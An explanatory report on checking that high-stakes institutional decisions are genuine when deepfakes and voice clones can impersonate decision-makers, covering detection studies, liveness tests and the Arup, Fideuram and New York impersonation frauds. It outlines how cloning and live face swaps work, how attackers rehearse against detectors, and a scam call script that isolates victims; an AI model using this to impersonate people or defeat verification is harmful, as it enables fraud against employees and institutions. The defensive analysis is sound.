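# Verifying that high-stakes institutional decisions are genuine when AI can impersonate decision-makers

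## What makes an institutional decision genuine

Institutions act through decisions that other people have to carry out. A board votes to sell a subsidiary and a lawyer signs the papers; a finance director approves a payment and a clerk sends it. The decision-maker is the person or body with the power to make the decision. The relying party is whoever must act on it and therefore needs to know that it is genuine. The decision reaches the relying party through a channel, such as a letter, an email, a phone call or a video call. The relying party seldom witnesses the decision being made, so it usually has to judge whether the decision is genuine from what came through the channel alone.

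On a telephone or video call, the voice or face used to be much of the proof of who was speaking, because only the real person's could appear live (Xavier, 2025, *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*). Deepfakes and voice clones have changed that. A deepfake is synthetic or altered video, image or audio that shows a real person saying or doing what they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice and is made from recordings of it. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) counts something as a deepfake once it is plausible enough to create a "credible false impression about who did what, when, or where". The paper adds that making such material takes fewer resources than authenticating it thoroughly. People are poor at spotting it, so a relying party has to know what to check besides a face or voice.

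Suppose an AI developer may not release a model to the public until its five-member safety committee approves the release. Approval requires a meeting with at least three members present and a majority of the votes cast. At 22:00 one evening, the engineer who will launch the new model receives a video call from someone with the chair's face and voice. The caller says that the committee has approved the release and that the engineer should go ahead tonight.

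An approval may be defective because the caller is a deepfake or for reasons unrelated to synthetic video, and a definition of genuineness has to cover both.

### The conditions

A decision is genuine when it meets six conditions:

1. Identity: it comes from the person or body it claims to come from.
2. Integrity: the text in the relying party's hands is the text which that person or body approved.
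3. Freshness: it is a current decision, and not a replay of an old one or a copy of one since withdrawn.
4. Authorisation: that person or body has the power to take this decision.
5. Procedural validity: the body followed its own rules on notice, quorum, voting and record.
6. Absence of coercion: nobody extracted it by threats.

Archivists had part of this list long before deepfakes. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* defines a record as authentic if it is what it purports to be and if its purported author made or sent it at the purported time. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. The coalition lists reliability separately, meaning that the contents give a full and accurate account of the facts. The separation matters because a committee secretary can write, sign and safely store minutes that describe a vote that never took place.

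Freshness is easy to overlook because digital signatures, the best-known technical protection, do not provide it. A digital signature is a value computed from a document and a secret key, which anyone with the matching public key can check. According to the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), digital signatures protect authenticity and integrity but do not protect against replay, in which an attacker captures a real message and sends it again. A signed "release approved" from March still verifies in November, when a different model is awaiting release. Signers can address this by including something in the text that ties it to one occasion, such as the model's version, a date, or a nonce (a value that the signer never uses twice with the same key). Withdrawal needs a separate check, because a resolution approved on Monday and rescinded on Wednesday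 will still verify on Thursday.

Tests of face, voice and key cannot detect coercion, because the coerced person is the real decision-maker and holds the real key. Under article 51 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by acts or threats against the state's representative. By contrast, the New York State Senate's *Rights of a Holder in Due Course*, a section of the state's code on cheques and promissory notes, allows a defence of duress against an innocent holder only where the duress makes the obligation void. So a decision can stand despite some pressure, and which pressure invalidates it depends on the body of law.

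### Authentication, authorisation and procedural validity

Authentication means establishing that a message or call comes from the person it appears to come from. Authorisation means establishing that this person has the power to take the decision. Both concern a person, while procedural validity concerns what a decision-making body did. A relying party can have full proof of any one of these without having any proof of the other two.

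Computing uses the first two words more narrowly. The glossary in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication as proving possession and control of an "authenticator", such as a password or a cryptographic device, bound to a particular account. This shows that someone holds the chair's device, but that person could be a thief. The glossary defines authorising as deciding to grant access, which software typically does by checking a person's attributes. The developer's systems may well let the chair's account press the release button even though the committee's rules don't give the chair that power. A log entry reading "authorised" would then be true only in the computing sense.

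Diplomats have kept the two apart for a long time. An envoy who comes to conclude a treaty produces "full powers", a document in which the competent authority of the state names that person as its representative. A passport without full powers authenticates the envoy and authorises nothing. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers need no such paper, because the office carries the power. If somebody without authority acts anyway, the act has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. (The United Nations convention also speaks of "authentication" of a treaty's text, by which it means fixing the definitive wording. In the terms used above, that is integrity.)

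Procedural validity matters because a committee must make decisions as a body. Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a digest of the American manual of meeting procedure, sets out default rules that statutes and an organisation's own bylaws can override. A body may never transact substantive business without a quorum. It may meet by telephone or video only if its bylaws specifically allow this, and all participants must be able to hear each other at the same time. Approval collected from members one by one is not valid board approval, even if every member agrees, because they had no meeting at which to debate the proposal. Under these defaults, if the engineer phones all five committee members, confirms their identities beyond doubt and hears each of them approve the release, the committee has still not approved it.

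The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that some utterances bring about what they describe, as when someone with the right office appoints a treasurer or declares a meeting open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* says that only an appropriate authority, speaking at the appropriate time and place, can do this. Otherwise the attempt is a "misfire", meaning that the words were spoken but no act took place. A committee's approval is an act of this kind, but the caller at 22:00 is only reporting an approval that the committee supposedly gave elsewhere. Even the real chair can make a false report, through haste or on purpose. Perfect authentication of the caller would therefore leave the engineer with one real person's word about an event the engineer did not see. Evidence of the committee's own act would settle the matter.

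### Three hard cases

The definition needs testing where the people are real and something is nevertheless wrong.

Suppose that the committee's rules let the chair alone halt a model already in use. An impostor posing as the head of testing reports a dangerous fault, and the chair believes it and orders a halt. The engineer now has an order from the real chair, in the chair's own words, given that evening, within the chair's powers and free of threats. All six conditions hold, so the order is genuine, although it rests on a lie. Identity failed earlier, in the impostor's message to the chair, who was then the relying party. If the real head of testing had told the lie, no identity check would have caught it.

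An order given by a deceived decision-maker can still be genuine, and courts draw the line in much the same place. In *Faison v. Lewis* (2015), the New York Court of Appeals considered a daughter's claim that a relative had used a forged deed to take her father's half-share in a Brooklyn house. Bank of America had later relied on that deed to secure a loan of $269,332. Assuming the deed was forged, the court held that it was void from the start, so the usual time limit for fraud claims did not protect the bank, and entering the deed in the public register did not make it valid. A deed that the owner really signed because of a fraud is only voidable. It transfers title until someone has it set aside, because the owner did assent, though mistakenly. Treaty law makes the same distinction. A state that another state has tricked into a treaty "may invoke" the fraud, but loses that right if it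 learns the facts and goes along anyway. If its representative was coerced, there was no consent to begin with. Neither deed law nor treaty law governs a safety committee, but they support putting coercion among the conditions and leaving deception out, because a deceived decision-maker has still made a decision and can reverse it on learning the truth.

When a real director exceeds their powers, the director's identity and the text of the decision are genuine, but the decision is not authorised because the director could not take it alone. The law may still hold the institution to it. The part of the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 headed *A company's capacity and related matters* protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. It treats the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in the company's constitution, and outsiders have no duty to enquire about such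 limits. *Have faith! A High Court ruling on Directors' Authority*, by the law firm Teacher Stern, describes a March 2025 ruling on a sale of a company's own shares. The directors had exceeded their authority and breached the company's articles, but the company could not use either fact to escape the deal.

A decision can therefore be binding without being genuine. When directors exceed their authority, the statute places the loss on the company rather than on an outsider who could not have known its internal limits. An engineer who works for the company and knows that releases need a committee vote has a weak claim to that protection. Similarly, under treaty law, a state cannot rely on a special restriction on its envoy's authority unless it notified the other side beforehand. An institution that wants outsiders to check authorisation has to tell them what the limits are.

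The remaining case is a real vote attached to a substituted text. The committee meets, with a quorum, and votes four to one to release the model to 200 outside testers. Somebody replaces the resolution with one that approves release to the general public, and sends it to the engineer with the true record of the vote. Only integrity fails. If the engineer telephones the chair and asks whether the committee approved the release, the real chair will truthfully answer yes, so the engineer has to confirm the wording of the resolution.

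The substitution can also happen earlier, so that members see one text on the screen while the file they sign contains another. In that case, the New York State Senate's code gives signers a defence, even against an innocent holder, if a misrepresentation led them to sign without knowing the essential terms or having a reasonable opportunity to learn them. That wording does not cover a signer who could have read the document but did not. Committee members therefore need a dependable way to see exactly what they are signing, and the time to read it.

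### False acceptance and false rejection

A relying party can act on a forged decision (false acceptance) or refuse a genuine one (false rejection). Tighter checks generally reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, because real decision-makers sometimes lose their authentication keys, miss calls or join meetings over bad connections.

Planners of nuclear command have worried for decades about what Arceneaux, a scholar at the University of Colorado, describes as the "always/never dilemma", in which weapons should always launch when ordered but never without proper authorisation. War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and security, notes that a state which puts "always" first may accept a greater risk of unauthorised use, and that a common way to manage the trade-off is to require two or more people to agree at various points in the chain of command. If two people must agree,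 either can block a forged order by refusing, but a real order will also be blocked if either is unavailable.

How strict to be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that the decision is genuine. Let *A* be the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and refusing has an expected cost of *pR*. Acting is the cheaper course when

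*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

For a payment, *A* is roughly the sum transferred, which the payer may never recover, and *R* is a late fee and an irritated supplier. If, for example, *A* is £1,000,000 and *R* is £10,000, the clerk should be about 99% sure that the instruction is genuine before paying. For an emergency stop, the figures are reversed: halting a service for an hour on a forged order might cost £10,000, while ignoring a real order might let £1,000,000 of harm continue, or harm that nobody can price. With these figures, a 1% chance that the order is real is enough to justify stopping.

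Where a product release falls between the two depends on whether the developer can take the product back. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off the next morning, limiting the damage to one night. If it has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can copy and run, it cannot recall them, so the required confidence rises towards that for a payment. Delay usually does only modest harm, but it does more when the new release fixes a dangerous fault in the version already in use.

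The formula doesn't account for an adversary. If people know that engineers will halt a service on a 1% suspicion, anyone who wants the service down can stop it with a mediocre forgery, and staff will stop responding after several false alarms. A low threshold therefore suits stops that are brief and easy to undo. Widespread forgery by itself also makes people more likely to reject genuine orders. Gazis and colleagues describe how authentic recordings become easier to dismiss as fake, and how public figures can exploit this doubt to deny real evidence, which is called the liar's dividend. A manager who dislikes a genuine stop order can likewise dismiss it as fake.

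Instead of acting or refusing at once, the engineer can usually wait and check. Impostors try to remove that option. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, calls the tactic "decision compression". The attacker reduces the time and channels available for confirmation by invoking urgency, rank and secrecy, and by keeping the victim's lines of communication occupied. Ashraf concludes that defences should protect the victim's decision and not only try to detect fake media. His model is a proposal, with a single case coded as a pilot, but it fits a call at ten at night with an instruction to go ahead at once. Işık (2026), who teaches cybersecurity at the business school IMD, sees the weakness in organisations themselves, where staff have learned to respond quickly to senior people. She argues that leaders must explicitly tell staff that they may slow things down without harming their careers.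 With that permission, the engineer can leave the model switched off until morning and accept a night's delay. If the caller had instead ordered a halt to a model already in use, it would be sensible to halt it first and check afterwards.

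## Recognising a face or a voice

The engineer who took the call at 22:00 recognised the chair's face and voice. Recognition is evidence of identity only to the extent that the real chair is more likely than an impostor to be recognised as the chair. If software makes the two almost equally likely, the engineer learns almost nothing. Researchers have measured how close voice clones come to this point. For video, they have mostly measured how people judge recorded clips, which is easier to measure.

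### How an impostor borrows a voice and a face

A voice clone begins with a recording of the target. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe the usual steps. A program called a speaker encoder turns the recording into numbers that represent what is distinctive about the voice. An acoustic model uses those numbers to predict how the voice would sound reading a typed text, and a vocoder turns the prediction into audible speech. The acoustic model has already learned to speak from other people's recordings, so it needs very little audio of the target.

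Voice conversion lets an impostor speak instead of type, which is less awkward in a conversation. The software extracts the words and pitch from the impostor's speech, discards the timbre and rebuilds the speech in the target's voice. The impostor can then hesitate, interrupt and answer questions normally.

The amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice has fallen quickly. Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, used about three hours of recordings to clone a professor, and their model trained on one hour of Angela Merkel's speech was unusable. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used a commercial service and about four minutes of speech per speaker. Sun and colleagues describe systems that work from a few seconds, so one conference talk by the chair, posted online,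 would be more than enough.

In a live face swap, software finds the impostor's face in each frame from their webcam, replaces it with the target's face at the same angle and with the same expression, and blends the edges. It sends the result to a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a physical webcam, so the video-call software transmits the altered picture like any other. The attacker doesn't have to break into a server or tamper with the network, as Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*.

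Face-swapping tools differ in how many images they need. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, report that DeepFaceLive, a popular free program, needs at least 5,000 varied images to learn a new face, which would be hard to collect for a mid-level manager. FaceShifter needs only one photograph but produces a poorer picture at high resolution. With both tools, the fake face follows the impostor's movements, so it nods and reacts at the right moments. A responsive caller therefore shows only that some live person is on the line. In the Arup fraud, a staff member paid out about $25 million before discovering this.

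### What listeners can hear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with the commercial service ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same person, without telling them that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs with two genuine clips of one person, 83.3% of pairs with a genuine clip and a clone of that person's voice, and 11.1% of pairs with two different people chosen because they sounded alike.

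Cloning makes recognising a voice weaker evidence of who is speaking. By these figures, the real speaker was about nine times as likely as a similar-sounding stranger to pass as the same person (100 / 11.1), but only 1.2 times as likely as a clone (100 / 83.3). These ratios are rough because they are based on medians and on clips that averaged about five seconds.

A much larger experiment produced nearly the same result for clones. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged two genuine recordings of one speaker to be the same person in 69% of responses, a genuine recording and a clone in 59%, and two different speakers of the same gender, age bracket and accent group in 26%. People found this task harder and often failed to match two genuine recordings of the same speaker, but the ratio of 69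 to 59 is again about 1.2. If the engineer initially thought the caller was equally likely to be the chair or an impostor using a clone, recognising the voice should raise the probability that the caller is the chair from 50% to about 54%.

Someone who has heard about deepfakes may instead listen for signs that the voice is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues tested this with 300 other listeners, playing one clip at a time. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They were right more often on longer clips, so people may have a somewhat better chance with a ten-minute call than with a five-second clip.

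In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability on the opening lines of scam calls. They wrote four scripts, had AI voices and human speakers deliver each one calmly and urgently, and played the 16 clips to 22 people. Listeners could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Mean accuracy was 37.5%, which they describe as worse than chance. However, someone who chose "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed at random on the rest would average the same score.

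A better guide is the sensitivity that Bhatti and colleagues calculated, written *d′*. Let *H* be the share of AI clips that a listener calls AI, and *F* the share of human clips that the same listener calls AI. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. When the two shares are equal, *d′* is zero, and the listener's answers carry no information about which clips are synthetic. In this experiment it was close to zero. Listeners took "um", pauses and audible breaths as signs of a human, and the researchers had written fillers and pauses into the scripts for both kinds of voice. The study is small, and its AI voices were stock commercial ones, so it measures whether people can hear that a voice is artificial and leaves open whether they would mistake it for somebody they know.

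People also mistake real voices for fake ones, and they do so more often than before. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 players and clips from 138 synthesis systems. Accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fake clips barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to use. The players had volunteered for a game about fakes, so they were probably more suspicious than someone answering a work call. Even so, a relying party who judges by ear may now reject many real decision-makers.

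Distraction seems to have little effect on how well people detect cloned voices. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, had 30 people listen to real and cloned newsreaders, sometimes while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. They were right 68% of the time without the digits and 66% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the same people heard clips over news footage in which the reader did not appear, they scored 75%. The digit task was light, though, and many participants found it no harder than listening alone. It also involved a different kind of strain from that on an engineer whose apparent superior is demanding an immediate release.

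### Familiar voices

The evidence is mixed on whether colleagues who have worked with the chair for years would detect a fake better than strangers in an experiment. Barnekow and colleagues played 10 real and 11 fake clips of their professor to 102 people and reported that listeners detected 37% of the fakes. Gohsen and colleagues cite this often-repeated figure as a result about people who knew the voice, which is misleading because it is an average over all listeners, and about two-thirds of the largest group did not know him.

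Students who knew the professor only from online lectures detected 55% of the fakes, and students who knew him in person detected 63%. His colleagues and other faculty members detected 27%, as did the group made up mostly of strangers. The students were younger, worked with computers and may have replayed clips against instructions, so familiarity may not explain why they did better. The scoring gave half weight to hesitant answers such as "rather fake", which makes these percentages hard to compare with those from other experiments. The clone was also made with 2021 software.

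Knowing someone might even make a clone of their voice easier to accept. Tang and Groh review earlier work showing that people tend to mistake two recordings of one unfamiliar speaker for two different speakers, and do so less often when they know the speaker. Someone who knows the chair well has heard them hoarse, tired and on bad connections, and has learned to accept all these variations as the chair's voice. They might also accept the small flaws in a clone. This is conjecture, and Lavan and colleagues suggest that clones may instead be less convincing to people who know the speaker well. Until tests with current clones and real colleagues settle the question, an institution shouldn't count on either effect.

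### Faces on a screen

People do somewhat better with recorded video than with still pictures. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, a 2026 study of fake face images, reviews earlier experiments in which untrained people were often near chance on high-quality fakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged videos and were right about 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real ones. They were equally confident about both, so their confidence did not indicate whether a clip was fake. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people accepted more than a quarter of the fake clips as real, and neither their brain signals nor their eye movements reliably distinguished real clips from fake ones.

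None of these experiments put people into a live call with an impostor, which could be easier or harder to detect than a fake clip. Kohler and colleagues note that face swaps made in real time are still of lower quality than those processed without a time limit, and a person on a call can ask questions. But most participants in these experiments knew that they were looking for fakes, unlike someone joining a routine meeting, and a small, compressed video window hides a lot of detail.

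### What machines can detect

Software can test a voice in two ways. Speaker verification checks whose voice it is, and banks use it to identify customers by telephone. A good clone is built to pass this test, and Tang and Groh warn that a bank's system would probably accept clones that some human listeners would reject. Deepfake detection checks whether a machine produced the sound, so it is the only one of the two aimed at AI impersonation.

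Detectors work well on material similar to their training data. Müller and Choong ran one alongside their listening game, and it was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players. Its accuracy exceeded 99% on four of the ten families of synthesis system but was only about 84% on two of the more modern ones. The researchers used their own detector, and Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice synthesis, but they warn that detectors generalise poorly to systems absent from their training data.

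Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of images, video and audio that circulated publicly in 2024, had also shown that detectors perform worse on such forgeries than on laboratory collections. Firc and colleagues still cite it in 2026 as a reason not to rely on passive detectors, which only analyse what they receive. The forgeries in the benchmark are now old, but the cause of the problem persists. Gazis and colleagues explain that the final stages of making a deepfake, such as smoothing, colour matching and re-encoding, remove many of the traces that detectors have learned, and that the traces change whenever the generators do.

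Kohler and colleagues looked for a cue that doesn't depend on blemishes in the picture. People in conversation look at each other's faces in a regular pattern, glancing away more when they speak than when they listen. The person checking a one-to-one call knows what the caller's screen shows and can estimate where on it the caller appears to be looking. A face swap slightly distorts the eyes, which disturbs the pattern. Using recorded conversations with 47 people and two face-swapping tools, they told real from fake with 82% accuracy, which is promising for a new kind of cue but far too low to rely on when approving a payment.

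### Asking the caller to do something

A liveness check tests that a camera or microphone is capturing a real person now. The simplest kind asks the caller to blink or turn their head. This stops somebody who is playing back a recording, but a live face swap copies the impostor's movements and passes. Firc and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, therefore used movement for another purpose, which was to push the swapping software into positions where it makes visible mistakes. Their system works as follows:

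1. The caller holds still for two seconds while the software records a baseline.
2. The software asks for a random series of actions, usually six. The caller may have to turn or lean, smile, cover part of the face with a hand, or do two things at once.
3. Each action has a time limit, and the software checks that the caller has performed it.
4. Throughout, two detectors examine the frames for signs of synthesis, and another program checks that the face remains the same person's.
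5. The software combines the results and accepts or rejects the session. A single very strong sign of synthesis is enough to reject it.

Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions. They appeared as themselves in 36, and in the other 72 they used DeepFaceLive or a second tool, FaceFusion, to take on one of 24 other identities. The area under the curve (AUC) measures a detector's performance as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. One detector reached 0.878 when the caller held still, although it had not trained on either tool. Its average across the requested actions was 0.988.

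Turning the head gave the best or nearly the best detection results against both tools, though with six volunteers the differences between single actions are uncertain. Covering part of the face made detection worse against FaceFusion, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for holding still. The researchers had switched on FaceFusion's optional mask, which leaves hands and other objects in front of the face out of the swap. They didn't repeat the test with the mask off, so they can't be sure that it caused the drop. People are often advised to ask a caller to pass a hand across their face, but the mask in this free tool may defeat that check.

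The complete system let through two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). One more rejected genuine session would have raised the second figure by almost three percentage points. The researchers left out sessions in which somebody ran out of time, and did not record how many there were. A busy director with a poor connection may fare worse than the volunteers did.

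Impostors were also slower, because the software takes time to draw the new face. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion. Timing alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session. It helped most with hand-over-face actions, the actions for which the picture was least useful against FaceFusion.

Timing tests become less useful as deepfake software gets faster. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, 2026) proposes a test in which the caller follows a moving dot of changing brightness while an infrared sensor records their eyes. A real eye begins to follow the dot after about 150 milliseconds, and the pupil reacts to the light after about 290. Rendering each frame of a deepfake adds to these delays. In Kably's computer simulation, the test separated real eyes from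 deepfakes with an AUC of about 0.95 when rendering added 50 milliseconds, 0.717 when it added 25, and 0.502, or chance, when it added none. Repeating the test ten times raised the 25-millisecond result to 0.966 but did not help when there was no delay.

Kably's simulation used no human participants and treated a deepfake as a genuine response plus a delay, so the result at zero delay follows from the setup. It still shows a real limit, because a test based on delay cannot detect a deepfake that has none, however often the test is repeated. Kably adds that an attacker could show the dot to a living accomplice and relay that person's real eye movements, which would pass the timing test at any speed.

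### When impostors are rare

Suppose a company screens 10,000 video calls with a system as good as the one in Brno, and one call in a thousand comes from an impostor. The system should catch 97.2% of the ten impostors, or 9.7 on average. It will also reject 11.1% of the 9,990 genuine callers, or about 1,109 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the callers it rejects will be impostors.

In general, let *q* be the share of calls that come from impostors, *d* the share of impostors that the system catches, and *f* the share of genuine callers that it rejects. The probability that an alarm is real is

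*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

When *q* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. The table varies only the false-alarm rate and holds the ten impostors and the 97.2% fixed.

| Genuine callers rejected | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 1,109 | 9.7 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.7 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.7 | 49% |

At the false-alarm rate in Brno, staff would see about a hundred false alarms for every real one and would learn to click through them. Even if the rate were about a hundred times lower, half the alarms would be false.

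The calculation is a strong reason not to screen every call, but a much weaker reason not to use a detector on a few important ones. A safety committee that approves ten releases a year by video would see about one false alarm a year, which it could check by telephoning the chair on a known number. Gazis and colleagues argue for using detection this way, as one layer among several. The starting probability that a call is fake also differs, since a call at ten at night with an order to act at once is much more suspicious than an average call.

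If the engineer, considering the hour and the hurry, puts the chance of an impostor at 20%, then at the Brno rates an alarm raises it to 69% and a pass lowers it to 0.8%. After a pass, the caller is 99.2% likely to be genuine, which would be just enough for the clerk in the earlier example, who needed about 99% before paying £1,000,000.

But those rates are for two tools that the researchers chose, and a real attacker can use a different one. Anyone who can obtain the detector can rehearse against it until a forgery passes. If the attacker's software gets through half the time instead of 2.8% of the time, a pass leaves a 12% chance of an impostor, and the clerk should not pay. An alarm would still raise the chance of an impostor from 20% to 53%, so it is a good reason to stop and check a payment or a release, even though a pass is a poor reason to approve one. Cryptographic authentication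 of the caller avoids this problem because it checks whether the caller holds a key and does not depend on the picture.

Even an alarm is not a reason to delay carrying out an order to halt a dangerous service, because at the Brno rates the order still has a 31% chance of being real. In the earlier example, a 1% chance was enough to justify stopping.

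## How impersonators obtain approval from real staff and directors

The people behind the large impersonation frauds of 2024 to 2026 persuaded somebody who already had access to a payment system to use it for them, so they did not need to break into it.

In these frauds, an impostor instructs an employee or director to make a payment, and that person believes the instruction and orders the payment. The impostor's instruction fails the identity condition, but the victim's order passes a bank's normal checks because the victim has the power to pay and logs in with their own credentials. The victim's order is also genuine under the definition given earlier, since a deceived decision-maker has still made a decision. The software then sends the money, as its designers intended.

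To stop this kind of fraud, somebody therefore has to check the instruction that the authorised person received, not just whether that person approved the payment.

### Arup, Hong Kong, 2024

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message in the name of the company's UK-based chief financial officer, asking for help with a secret transaction. The employee correctly suspected phishing.

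The fraudsters then invited the employee to a group video call in which every other participant was fake. The participants appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues whom the employee recognised, and the employee's doubts went away. The employee gave a short self-introduction, the figures on the screen gave instructions, and the meeting ended abruptly. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video beforehand from recordings publicly available online.

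If the police were right, the fraudsters didn't need a live face swap. An unexpected question to any of the fake colleagues might have exposed the fraud, but a junior participant has little chance to ask one in a meeting where a senior officer is giving instructions.

Over the following days the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The fraud came to light about a week after the first message, when the employee contacted headquarters. Arup later said that nobody had compromised its internal systems.

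The employee's first judgement was correct, but the people under suspicion supplied the evidence that changed the employee's mind. An enquiry to headquarters on the first day would have taken a few minutes. Even after the first transfer, it would have saved most of the money, because each of the 15 transfers was worth about HK$13 million if they were of similar size.

### Fideuram, Italy, February 2026

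The victim at Arup was an employee taking orders from superiors. At Fideuram, a private bank owned by the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, the fraudsters first targeted the chairman.

The fraud ran from 23 to 25 February 2026. It started with a WhatsApp message from an unfamiliar number in the name of Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. According to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026), the sender asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a financial deal abroad that interested Intesa. The sender claimed that practical reasons prevented Intesa, a far larger bank, from making the transfers alone, according to Avico's *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram* (2026).

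The fraudsters then used AI to clone the voice of a well-known business lawyer, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). They also forged a power of attorney, a document by which one person authorises another to act for them. The request relied on the chief executive's authority, but the fraudsters impersonated the chief executive only by text message. They used the cloned voice for the lawyer, who seemed to confirm the request.

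The money had to leave through the treasury, so its head was another person who might have objected. The fraudsters had sent the treasury head a separate false message that fitted the same story, so the request from inside the bank matched something the treasury head already believed.

Fideuram sent eleven transfers totalling about €95.2 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong. A Portuguese bank raised the alarm. Banks in several countries worked together to recover part of the money, but at least €36 million had been converted into cryptocurrency and remained untraced, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). Other Italian reports put the missing sum at up to €39.5 million. On either figure, Fideuram recovered about three-fifths of the money.

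Even if Messina really had sent the message, it would have been doubtful whether the chief executive of a parent company could order payments from a subsidiary's treasury by writing to its chairman. The bank's own rules would determine whether such an order was authorised, so the request could be questioned without detecting the forgery, however convincing the voice was. A strict rule that nobody, of any rank, can start such a transfer by message would have made the impersonation useless.

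### The New York indictment, November 2026

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men for impersonating chief executives and lawyers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the alleged total at $129 million. ("Super intelligence" is the department's term for what the indictment calls artificial intelligence.) Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom, and extradition requests are pending. No court has tested the allegations, and Heaton (2026) reports in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that lawyers for one of the men deny the charges.

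The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Prosecutors describe a routine:

1. An employee, usually in accounting, receives an email in the name of the company's chief executive asking for help with a confidential transaction.
2. The group arranges a telephone or video call and uses AI to imitate the chief executive's voice, and sometimes the face.
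3. The supposed chief executive refers the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm who is working on the deal.
4. Someone in the group plays the lawyer, and eventually tells the employee where to send the money.
5. The employee wires it, and the group converts it into cryptocurrency.

Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, quotes from the indictment to show how one attempt began. On 8 October 2024, an employee at a large New York investment bank received an email through an electronic signature service saying "We need to loop you into a deal". The email included a non-disclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to contact about a compliance call later that day.

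The signature service made the email look like ordinary deal paperwork. Delivery through such a service shows only that somebody used it, not that the sender was the chief executive. Signing the agreement also meant promising silence before there was any payment to raise suspicion.

The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, often among the 50 largest in the world, so an employee who looked up the name would find a real person with a suitable job. The employee could not tell from this search whether the caller was that lawyer, but could have checked by calling the firm's switchboard.

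One defendant, Jacob Soall, allegedly kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call". In the passages that Brinsa quotes, the lawyer mentions insider trading and says that confidentiality matters more than usual, for legal and regulatory reasons, because the company being acquired is publicly listed. The lawyer then says that the chief executive expected the employee to ask whether "anyone else had been NDA'd", and that the answer is "not yet". A careful employee who wanted to consult a colleague would thus be told that the boss had foreseen the question and that nobody else may know.

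The routine worked on the investment bank employee, who authorised a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office staff, who process payments after others approve them, stopped it. The indictment does not include their reason. According to prosecutors, the group used the same approach the following month to take about $2.68 million from a Rhode Island bank.

The approach and the sum were nearly the same at the two banks, but the outcomes differed. The cases show that deceiving the approver need not lose the money if somebody later in the process can hold the payment. But it is unclear why the back office caught this one. Staff might have noticed an unusual receiving account, followed a rule about large first payments, or simply been lucky, and each explanation would suggest a different control.

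### Borrowed authority, secrecy and urgency

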